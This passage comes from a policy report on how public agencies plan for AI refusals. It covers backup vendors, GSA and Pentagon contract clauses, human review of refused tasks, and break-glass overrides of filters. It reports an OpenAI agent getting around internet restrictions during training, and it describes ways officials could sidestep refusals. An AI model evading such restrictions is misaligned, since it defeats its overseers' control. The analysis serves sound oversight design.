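An agency should switch to a backup automatically during an outage, because the first model has not refused the request. But until the outage ends, only the backup guards against abuse, and in this example it stops 20% of abusive requests. An official who wanted an abusive task done could wait for an outage, or cause one by suspending the first vendor's account. An agency with two approved backups should therefore use the stricter one during outages and keep the more permissive one for tasks on the false-alarm list. If the stricter backup refuses a request, the agency can send it to a person, just as it would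 if the first model had refused.

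## Writing contract terms on refusals, notice and exit

A contract can settle which refusals a vendor may build in, how much warning the agency gets of a change, and how long service continues after either side decides to leave, but it can't guarantee that a model will answer. The agency can forbid refusals based on the vendor's own policies, accept a short list of limits, or accept refusals in general and require disclosure, notice, quick responses and help with leaving.

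| Terms | Trained refusals | Classifier blocks | Vendor withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals under vendor policy | Remain, unless the vendor must retrain the model | The vendor has to adjust or remove the filter | Can still happen |
| Listed limits | Remain, including mistakes outside the list | Remain, including mistakes outside the list | Can still happen, for example after a dispute over the list |
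| Disclosure, notice and help | Remain, but the agency knows where to expect them | Remain, but the vendor must respond quickly | Can still happen, but usually with time to prepare |

### The ban on refusals that GSA proposed in March 2026

On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the GSA released a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or model provider's "discretionary policies". However, vendors would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numerical values it learns in training.

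That exception would have left many refusals in place, because training stores learned refusals in the model's weights and the vendor could have kept them. The ban would have applied mainly to what surrounds the model, such as filters, system prompts and usage policies, so its effect would have varied greatly between products. It could have removed most of GPT-5.5's refusals in Wintermute and colleagues' biology test, which came from a filter, but few of GPT-5.2's in EdgeRunner's military test, which seem to have come from the model itself.

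The draft also did not define "discretionary policies", so a vendor could have claimed that a biology filter was a legal or safety necessity. It was unclear whether a trained refusal would have been allowed or would have been a breach that the vendor had to fix, perhaps by supplying a different model.

The draft set no deadline for dealing with a refusal. The government could suspend use of the system until the vendor solved a performance problem, but in an emergency that would also stop the tasks the system was still performing. Contractors would have owed decommissioning costs if an agency ended the contract over separate rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, but the draft had no similar provision for refusals. An agency and a vendor could have rewritten the licence terms in an individual order.

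### The arguments for and against the ban

The government's case rests on accountability. Laws and elected officials already determine what agencies may do, so a company's usage policy should not add limits that voters never approved and the company can change. Pentagon officials had argued this in their dispute with Anthropic. Banning such limits would also spare agencies from negotiating individual uses with each vendor.

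Contractors objected partly because many of them resell models they don't control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law-firm note, describes contractors who rely on a click-through agreement with the model's provider that they cannot negotiate. The draft would still have made such a contractor responsible for the provider's compliance, so the contractor could have breached its federal contract because of a filter that only the provider could switch off.

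In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) list the broad licence and the ban among the biggest practical concerns for contractors using commercial platforms with built-in safeguards. They advise contractors to record every time a model declines a request relevant to government work, as evidence of technical limits. Agencies should keep the same record so they know which refusals to raise in the next negotiation.

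A ban would also weaken protection against abuse, because an official who wants to misuse a model will claim the request is lawful. Removing filters from an agency's account would also help an intruder who stole the account.

### What GSA adopted instead

GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, removed the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin and colleagues. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the work defined in the contract and the model's "commercially available features". An agency would therefore normally get the product as sold, including its filters. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still had concerns about passing obligations on to developers of open-weight models. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports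 that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. Law firms' accounts of the final text do not report that the ban has returned.

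The final clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes. But the clause has no rule against refusals, so a vendor's policy of declining certain requests probably doesn't conflict with it. The clause does regulate notice and exit, as the table shows.

| Event | Contractor's deadline | Limitation for continuity planners |
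|---|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as replacing a model | 30 calendar days beforehand | Too short to approve a new substitute |
| The provider announces a model's retirement | 5 business days after the provider's notice | The agency depends on how much notice the provider gives |
| A change weakens safeguards or degrades performance | 7 calendar days | The warning may arrive after the change |
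| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after learning of it | An ordinary refusal is probably not a violation |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | An ordinary refusal is not a security incident |

The seven-day rule covers changes that reduce "safety guardrails", increase bias or make outputs less accurate or useful, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Continuity planners also need to know when a filter becomes stricter, but the rule covers this only if the extra refusals count as degraded performance. Even then, the warning could come too late, because under a similar rule Jack Darcy might have heard about the Gemini update a week after it disabled his applications.

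The clause also doesn't cover some models. It applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It normally doesn't apply if the AI is incidental to the product. The notice rules might therefore not cover a mapping platform with a built-in model, even if an essential function depends on that model.

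Two of the government's rights can help it detect refusals. It can run automated assessments of a model for safety, truthfulness and any other factor it chooses, so an agency can repeat its refusal test. Contractors must also provide a summary of the steps that an agent or other multi-step system records, which could show where the system stopped. They don't have to include the model's internal reasoning.

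### OpenAI's listed limits

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon combines stated limits with technical control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he announced the deal in February 2026 that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI also keeps control of its safeguards on the classified network, according to Outlook Business, whereas Anthropic's limits were purely contractual.

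When a contract lists the work an AI system won't do, the agency can arrange another lawful way of doing it or decide in advance that nobody should. But the list covers only what the vendor means to block, and a filter will also block other work by mistake. A filter against mass surveillance might stop an analyst from matching names on a list of people missing after an earthquake. The contract should treat such a block as a defect and set a deadline for fixing it. Since the vendor can change the filter, the agency also needs the right to test updates before they take effect.

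A promised refusal rate, such as the "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed Pentagon document, is much less useful than a list. A vendor could meet almost any target by choosing the test questions, as GPT-5 Mini's opposite results in the EdgeRunner and ARMOR tests suggest. A contract that includes a rate must also specify the test requests, the system settings and whether deflections count as refusals.

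### Why 15 business days is too long

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language for the administration's "unbiased AI" principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. MeriTalk reported that a contractor has 15 business days to respond after a written notice that an output appears to violate these principles. The rule isn't specifically aimed at refusals, though a buyer might be tempted to copy its deadline for them.

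Fifteen business days is at least three weeks. The functions of the imaginary state emergency agency can wait between 10 minutes and 5 days, so all of them would fail long before the deadline. The contractor also only has to respond by then, even if the problem isn't fixed, and the fifteen days don't start until someone sends a written notice.

Pentagon officials can adapt the contract language to each purchase, so they could add a faster procedure for refusals. They may also ask vendors for acceptable use policies and for information about content moderation and other safeguards, which an agency can use to learn which subjects are likely to cause refusals. A vendor may reasonably worry that a detailed list would help attackers evade its filters, so the agency should be willing to keep the details confidential.

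The contract should provide an emergency telephone number that someone with authority over the filters answers at any hour. That person might have 15 minutes to take the call and an hour to lift the block or confirm that it will stay. An hour may be enough to change a filter setting, but not to retrain a model. Staff should start the fallback without waiting for the decision.

An ordinary uptime guarantee won't cover refusals. A promise of 99.9% availability limits downtime to about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but a system that blocks every question about a chemical leak still counts as available. The agency could instead demand compensation if the vendor fails to answer an emergency call or give notice of a change. Charging the vendor for each refusal would be a mistake, because the vendor could save money by making the system accept abusive requests too.

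### Suspensions, pauses and retirements

A no-refusal clause applies only while the service is running. GSA's March draft also made the government's licence irrevocable, but a licence is only permission to use something. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the agency can't use it once the vendor switches it off.

A contract also cannot override a government order. The standard federal terms for commercial purchases generally excuse a contractor that fails to deliver because of a government act beyond its control. The export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was such an act, and any agency using the models would have lost access along with every other customer.

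No public report seems to identify an essential government function that stopped because of the suspension. Fable 5 was so new that agencies had had little time to come to depend on it, and the Pentagon's reported use of Mythos may have involved an earlier version. Anthropic disabled only those two models, so a contract that guaranteed access to an older one could have kept a weaker service running.

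OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. The company said it would pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the phrase could in principle cover customers' agents. But the press treated the move as a pause in training, and there seems to be no public evidence that government customers lost service. An agency that relies on agents should ask its vendor whether a safety pause would stop them, and whether the model could still answer questions without tools.

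Retirements affect government customers more predictably, because an agency that stays on a fixed version will lose it when the vendor ends support. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Under the final clause, a contractor must make best efforts to provide access to the successor when an outside provider retires a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This access is less useful without a period of overlap, because the agency needs both models to compare their refusals.

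Suppose a provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model, and the contractor takes a week to pass the notice on. The agency then has 53 days to test the successor, fix its prompts and retrain staff. That may be enough if the new model already has security approval, but the Pentagon needed 220 days to stop using Claude.

### How long the old service should continue

Let *R* be the number of days the agency needs to bring a replacement into use, *N* the notice before the contract ends, and *S* the days of continued service afterwards. The agency will be without a model for

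*R* − *N* − *S* days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a replacement time of 220 days, 30 days' notice and 60 days of continued service, the gap is 130 days. An agency with a second model that it can bring into use in 45 days would have no gap. Agencies without a ready substitute should therefore negotiate harder for notice and continued service.

The final GSA clause requires contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard machine-readable formats, and to avoid restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. When the contract ends, they must also delete the data and anything they built specifically for the government, including the weights of specially trained models, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The agency should delay this deletion until the replacement works, because it may otherwise lose the old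 outputs it needs to judge the new model.

Ownership of prompts can be harder to settle. Under GSA's March draft, both users' prompts and system prompts were government data. The final clause lets contractors keep existing workflows, configurations and scripts they developed for several customers. A platform like Maven may contain some prompts that belong to the agency and others that belong to the contractor, so the contract should list the ones the agency can take with it. The agency should also export its test requests and record of refusals so it can retest its prompts on the new model.

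### A model schedule

The terms below are a starting point for buying a hosted model. An agency should adjust the suggested time limits to its own maximum tolerable delays. A county may have too little bargaining power to get all of these terms from a large vendor, but it could buy jointly with other agencies. If a vendor rejects a term, the agency should record the gap in its risk worksheet and strengthen the fallback for the affected tasks.

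| Term | What the vendor agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Refusal categories | List the subjects on which the model or its filters may decline lawful requests, with sensitive details in confidence. Treat blocks outside the list as defects. |
| Advance testing | Give the agency 30 days to test new models and filter settings on its own requests, and keep the old version available during that time. Report urgent safety changes the same day. |
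| Emergency contact | Answer calls about refusals within 15 minutes at any hour. Within one hour, lift the block or confirm that it will stay. |
| Minimum notice | Give 180 days' notice before retiring a model or ending the service. If a government order or a serious danger requires a faster stop, tell the agency immediately. |
| Service during exit | Continue the service on the same terms for 90 days after the contract ends. If one model has to stop at once, provide an older approved model where the law allows. |
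| Prompts and data | Export the agency's data, prompts, test results and refusal records in open formats. Delete the vendor's copies only after the agency confirms in writing that the replacement works. |

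## Sending refused tasks to a human decision-maker

When a refusal is not a known false alarm, the agency should send the task to someone other than the requester. This reviewer first decides whether anyone should do the task and, if so, how to do it.

### The handover record

Suppose a winter power cut hits the imaginary state agency. A dispatcher asks a model which residents depend on oxygen machines at home, and the model declines because the answer would reveal health data. The reviewer needs a record like this one:

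| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original request | The dispatcher's exact words |
| Stated reason for refusal | The model cited private health data; no filter code |
| Deadline | 3:40 p.m., when the first backup batteries run out |
| Already done | The model found 212 records but released none; one retry with the purpose added also failed |
| Options | Do it by hand, narrow it, use another system, ask a lawyer or drop it |

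*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar package that also includes the saved state of the job, so that work can resume where it stopped, and any next steps the agent proposes, clearly labelled as suggestions.

Software should copy the request into the record instead of having a model summarise it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how firm limits can weaken when one language model writes a handover for another. In its test tasks, a fixed source record specifies who can resolve the problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is allowed. An agency can attach these three facts to every escalation.

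Categorizing refusals helps send each one to the right reviewer. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for joint work by people and AI agents, an agent that declines a task picks a category such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. A policy conflict might go to a lawyer, and missing evidence to an analyst. The reviewer should still treat the stated reason as a clue, because a model's explanation of its refusal may be wrong.

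The five options would work as follows for the oxygen list:

- By hand, a clerk looks up the addresses in the source database.
- A narrower request covers only homes inside the blackout area and leaves out diagnoses.
- Another system runs the search, if the agency has approved it for health data.
- A lawyer on call advises whether volunteers may see the list.
- The dispatcher drops the request because the power company has already phoned everyone on its own medical register.

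The first three options all get the task done, so none of them suits an improper request. If the reviewer doesn't check whether the task is proper, manual work becomes a way around the refusal.

### Who decides

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agency can use the same two tests to assign refused tasks.

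| Harm if the task is improper | Example | Who decides | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and easy to undo | Summarising complaints that quote threats | Shift supervisor | Staff do it by hand |
| Serious but reversible | Reassigning shelter beds using medical notes | Duty officer from another team | A deputy decides |
| Serious and permanent | Giving out residents' addresses | Official responsible for the function, with a lawyer on call | A deputy of equal authority decides |
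| Loss of liberty or basic rights | Listing everyone who attended a rally | Agency head and an independent lawyer, who must both agree | The task stays refused |

The oxygen list belongs in the third row because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it. The deadline affects how quickly the official must answer, but it doesn't move the decision to someone more junior.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises naming the person or role that owns each decision, because otherwise nobody is accountable for it. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge an AI system. Someone who reviews refusals needs the same resources to challenge a colleague who wants the task done.

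Requesters can narrow or drop a refused request without a review. If they want the refusal reversed, someone else should decide, preferably someone who does not report to them. Requesters have already decided that the task is proper, and they are usually under the most pressure to finish it. Self-review would also let an intruder with a stolen account approve their own request.

A formal sign-off can mean little when the requester controls it, as a court case about humanities grants shows. In 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, put descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They acknowledged not examining any applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. The cancellation letters carried the signature of the grant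 agency's acting chairman, but The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that DOGE had put it there.

In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants unconstitutional. She rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). ChatGPT answered the questions, so the case concerns recommendations, not refusals. But an agency would have the same problem with a refused task if it let the people requesting the task sign in the reviewer's place.

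### How long a refused task waits

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the delay for a single reviewer. If the reviewer can complete *μ* cases an hour and *λ* new cases arrive each hour, the mean time from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case can complete six an hour. The table shows what happens as arrivals increase.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | Cases that take over an hour |
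|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 5 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 6 or more | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Increasing arrivals from 4 to 5.5 cases an hour raises the workload by 38% but quadruples the average delay. An agency that wants 95% of decisions within an hour can give this reviewer at most three cases an hour, which leaves the reviewer idle half the time. That idle time keeps delays short, so a manager who sees it as waste and assigns more cases will miss the target.

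The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly, and that the reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. Refusals in an emergency are likely to arrive in clusters, which makes delays longer. Taking the most urgent cases first helps those cases but delays the others.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a refusal rate means little to planners until they convert it into a number of cases. If staff send 200 requests an hour and models refuse 2% of them, the reviewer gets four cases an hour. A reviewer who can handle six an hour will keep up. If an emergency triples the requests, the reviewer gets 12 cases an hour and falls behind by six every hour. After three hours, 18 cases are waiting. Once arrivals return to four an hour, the reviewer can clear only two of the waiting cases an hour, so the backlog lasts another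 nine hours.

When 5.5 cases arrive an hour, a second reviewer working from the same queue cuts the average time from two hours to about 13 minutes. During the surge of 12 an hour, three reviewers would keep it at about 14 minutes. The agency therefore needs two deputies who already have written authority, access to the records and practice with real cases. It also needs a rule for calling them, such as when three cases are waiting or the oldest has waited 15 minutes, because the reviewer may otherwise be too busy to ask for help.

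*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the organisation adds reviewers, slows the system down or pauses low-priority agents. There can be too many cases for people to read them all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Those flags are not refusals, and a state agency would have far fewer cases, but it should also reserve its reviewers for cases that need judgement.

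The agency also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, treats an unanswered request for approval as denied if the wait exceeds the time in which someone could undo the action. Besanson argues that approving by default would make human oversight meaningless whenever reviewers were busy. Because denial by default can halt urgent lawful work, the table of decision-makers applies it only to the most dangerous tasks.

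### How well people review machine judgements

No published experiment seems to have measured how well people review AI refusals. The closest studies concern recommendations, requests for permission and AI-written code, and they suggest that reviewers make two opposite errors.

Human decision-makers can show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates, doing half of each set under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

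Even experienced professionals can defer too much to an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A reviewer who can uphold a refusal with one click but has to write a page to reverse it may therefore uphold too many refusals.

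More encouragingly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find the bias had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a military target identification exercise. Trust in an algorithm's advice was better calibrated among the cadets than among similar members of the public. However, the cadets were volunteers taking a survey, not officers in combat.

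People can also dismiss a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A reviewer who overrides a justified refusal under stress makes a similar mistake.

This second error may be common. In an exploratory analysis from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve an AI agent's actions as it worked allowed 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond its task. In an early sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules in advance blocked even less overreach than those who judged each action as it came up. An agency should therefore test its list of known false alarms with abusive requests before using it to bypass reviewers.

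Approval can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also checking less carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

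Reviewers may wrongly uphold a refusal because they trust the machine, or wrongly reverse it out of habit or because the requester is impatient. Nobody yet knows which tendency is usually stronger, so each agency has to measure this among its own reviewers.

### The doctor's duty to refer

Medicine already has rules for professionals who decline lawful work. In much of Europe, a doctor who refuses to perform abortions on grounds of conscience must help the patient find another provider. *Unconscionable*, an article on contraception and conscience, describes two versions of this duty. French law requires objecting doctors to refer the patient to a colleague who will perform the abortion. British guidance requires them to tell patients that they have a right to see another doctor and give them enough information to do so.

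Some doctors believe that even referring a patient means taking part in something wrong. Nordberg, Skirbekk and Magelssen (2014), in *Conscientious objection to referrals for abortion*, interviewed seven Norwegian general practitioners with such objections and found them markedly ambivalent about their own refusals. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a systematic review, reports the same dispute over assisted dying. A Canadian court accepted that compulsory referral infringes doctors' freedom of conscience in a non-trivial way, but held that the need for fair access to care justified it. In practice, some objectors refer certain patients and not others, according to people interviewed for *How Are Healthcare Providers Conscientiously Objecting to Abortion in Australia?*

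*Conscience at the End of Life* makes a different criticism. If the objector hands the patient over promptly, nobody asks whether the refusal came from a factual mistake, prejudice or sound moral insight, so the system in effect treats the objector as wrong.

This criticism matters more for government AI than the argument about doctors' consciences. A doctor who objects to a procedure refers the patient to someone willing to perform it. Sending every refused task to the most willing official would have the same weakness as always switching to the most permissive vendor. An agency should refer refused tasks as promptly as doctors refer patients, but to someone who is free to say no.

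Some authors cited in the review would compel an objecting doctor to act in an emergency if no one else could. Forcing an AI system to do a task it has refused would require an override, which needs stricter conditions than an ordinary review of the refusal.

### Learning from decisions without making review a formality

Recorded decisions can reveal over-refusals that no individual user would notice. The agency should save each decision with its reasons, the task template and the model version, and then group the cases. If reviewers reverse 48 of 50 refusals from one template, the agency probably needs to correct the template, ask the vendor to adjust a filter or add the task to its list of known false alarms. Someone else should check a sample of those reversals first, because the reviewers may have approved the tasks carelessly.

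Reviewers who often reverse refusals also come to expect false alarms. In the earlier health department example, a filter blocked 200 harmless requests and 9 dangerous ones in a month. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer, because one who approved all 209 without reading them would be right 96% of the time and would let through every dangerous request.

Removing known false alarms raises the share of dangerous requests among the remaining cases and gives reviewers more time for each. If the list removes 160 of the 200 harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones, reviewers see 49 cases, of which 18% are dangerous, and have about four times as long for each case.

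*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI system's. That is difficult here, because reviewers know that a system refused every case in the queue. The agency can add tasks that no system refused, and hide any reason a system gave for refusing until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. It can also test reviewers by planting abusive requests, with a controller ready to stop any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch all 30 planted requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar requests they miss.

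Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. If 18% of cases deserve rejection, a careful reviewer would approve 20 in a row by chance only about 2% of the time. A run that long is a good reason for a second person to reread the cases.

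## Emergency override of refusals under a break-glass rule

If a lawful task is about to miss its deadline and the fallbacks have failed, an agency may want to lift the restriction that caused the refusal. Break-glass access lifts it temporarily and leaves a record for review. Hospitals have long used break-glass access for patients' records, and their logs show that emergency use easily becomes routine.

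### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals usually let staff open only the records they need for their own role. This causes trouble when, for example, an unconscious patient arrives on a ward that has never treated them, so clinicians can override the restriction. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* explains that the term "break-the-glass" comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later.

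The US health-privacy rule *Technical safeguards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires organisations that hold electronic health records to have a procedure for obtaining necessary information during an emergency. They must also give each user a unique identifier, and record and examine activity in their systems. The rule doesn't specify who may use the emergency procedure, how long access lasts or whether the user must give a reason, so hospitals decide these points themselves.

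### How the exception becomes routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for an audit for misuse to be feasible. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

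Norway's national audit office found similar problems when it tested four hospital trusts in 2014. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that the record systems accepted any word or character as a reason. Access under the ordinary exception lasted from one to 24 hours, depending on the trust. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's override also opened the record to other staff for the full 24 hours.

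The most detailed figures come from a hospital in Porto, where Portuguese law limits genetic information to specialists. From May 2009, other staff who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and had to give a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, counted 6,175 attempts by the end of 2012, 91% of them by people outside the authorised group. These people went ahead 55% of the time and otherwise gave up. The warning probably put off some who were just curious, but it may also have put off clinicians who needed the report.

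Only 40% of the overrides cited urgency. In another 27%, users said they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. Among the reasons users wrote themselves, the most common was that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One user gave the same reason for all 131 of their overrides. Many of these cases look like ordinary care by people the access list had left out.

Attempts per genetic report hardly changed after the warning. Attempts rose from about 55 a month to 144, but the number of reports also rose, from 2,875 to 7,774. An agency that tracks its overrides should likewise compare them with the volume of work, because a rising count may not reflect a growing habit.

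When overrides are frequent, it is better to correct the ordinary rule. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) concluded that access rules should follow the way care actually works. If an agency overrides the same AI filter for the same kind of task three times in three months, it should ask the vendor to adjust the filter or apply for standing access. Otherwise staff will come to treat the emergency procedure as a routine step.

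### Emergency surveillance with a judge's approval afterwards

US law on foreign intelligence surveillance has a stricter emergency procedure. A judge normally has to approve electronic surveillance of a foreign power or its agents before it begins. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* allows the Attorney General to start without an order after reasonably determining that there is no time to get one and that the facts meet the usual standard for issuing one.

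When authorising the surveillance, the Attorney General must tell a judge, and must apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it sought, when the judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

If no judge approves the surveillance, the government can't use the results as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. Officials also can't use or disclose information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The government must keep applications and orders for at least ten years.

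The procedure has weaknesses that could carry over to an AI rule. The Attorney General both authorises the surveillance and assesses compliance with the bans. A 2014 blog post, emptywheel's *USA Freedumber Weakens FISC's Authority over Abuse of Emergency Queries*, called a very similar ban in another surveillance power "pathetic". There seems to be no published count of how often judges refuse approval afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the review catches mistakes.

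Congress has also extended the deadline, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law, printed in the Statutes at Large, to 72 hours in December 2001 and seven days in 2008. More time may produce better applications, but it also lets surveillance that a judge would reject run seven times as long as the 1978 law allowed.

### The parts of a break-glass rule for AI

An agency can build its own rule from the same parts.

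| Part | Hospital records | Emergency surveillance | AI refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patient needs care and normal access fails | No time to get an order that the facts would justify | A lawful task will miss its maximum tolerable delay and the fallbacks have failed |
| Authorised people | Often a wide range of clinical staff | The Attorney General | Two named officials, neither of whom made the request |
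| Restriction lifted | The lock on one patient's record | The need for a judge's approval beforehand | One filter, for named users |
| Excluded uses | Reading a record with no medical reason | Surveillance that would not qualify for an order | Anything outside the stated task, and a fixed list of forbidden tasks |
| Expiry | 1 to 24 hours in the Norwegian trusts | At most seven days | When the task ends, or after a fixed number of hours |
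| Outside notice | The patient, if able to see the log | A judge, at the time of authorisation | A body the agency doesn't control, at the time of approval |
| Later review | Hospital managers, often only after a complaint | The judge, in every case | An independent reviewer, in every case |
| Penalty | Warning or dismissal | A ban on using the information | Limits on using the output, and discipline for the people responsible |

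Prosecutors gain much less from making a recording if they can't use it in court. But if an official wanted the answer to a technical question, a later ban on using it can't make anyone forget it. An AI rule therefore also needs penalties for individuals, such as loss of the authority to approve overrides. Hospitals do penalize individuals for misuse. The University Hospital of North Norway, for example, registered 22 breaches involving patient records over three years, and it dismissed two people and gave nine others written warnings.

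The trigger should also require evidence that the refusal is causing the delay. If the model lacks a document or the account has expired, lifting a filter adds risk without solving the problem.

### Why a filter is easier to lift than a trained refusal

A safety classifier runs separately from the model, so a vendor can change the classifier's settings for one approved account without changing the model that everybody else uses. The change can take effect quickly, cover a single subject and end at a set time.

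A model's trained judgement is spread across its weights, so a vendor normally has to train another version to make the model more willing to do a task. It then has to test that version for side effects, such as greater willingness to do other tasks, host it separately and control who uses it. None of this fits into an emergency lasting a few hours, so the vendor can move a customer to a permissive version quickly only if it has already built one.

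OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a cybersecurity programme that gives approved customers existing models with "reduced friction" from safeguards that might otherwise interrupt legitimate security work. To make the model itself less likely to refuse such work, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and released it to a smaller group.

A break-glass rule should therefore guarantee only that a filter will be lifted. The model may still decline the task afterwards, so staff need to keep the manual fallback running. The model's trained judgement also provides some protection if officials approved something they shouldn't have.

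### Vetted access granted in advance

Some vendors now verify users before any emergency and give them standing access to less restricted models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 and expanded in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users verify their identity, and those who provide more evidence that they defend computer systems can apply for higher tiers, which include access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach.

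OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems destructively or without permission. OpenAI may also restrict its permissive models where it can see little of how customers use them, for example if it keeps none of their data. That could be a problem for government customers, who often want the vendor to see as little as possible.

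Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and its biology programme with the US government are also forms of vetted access.

| | Vetted access | Break-glass access |
|---|---|---|
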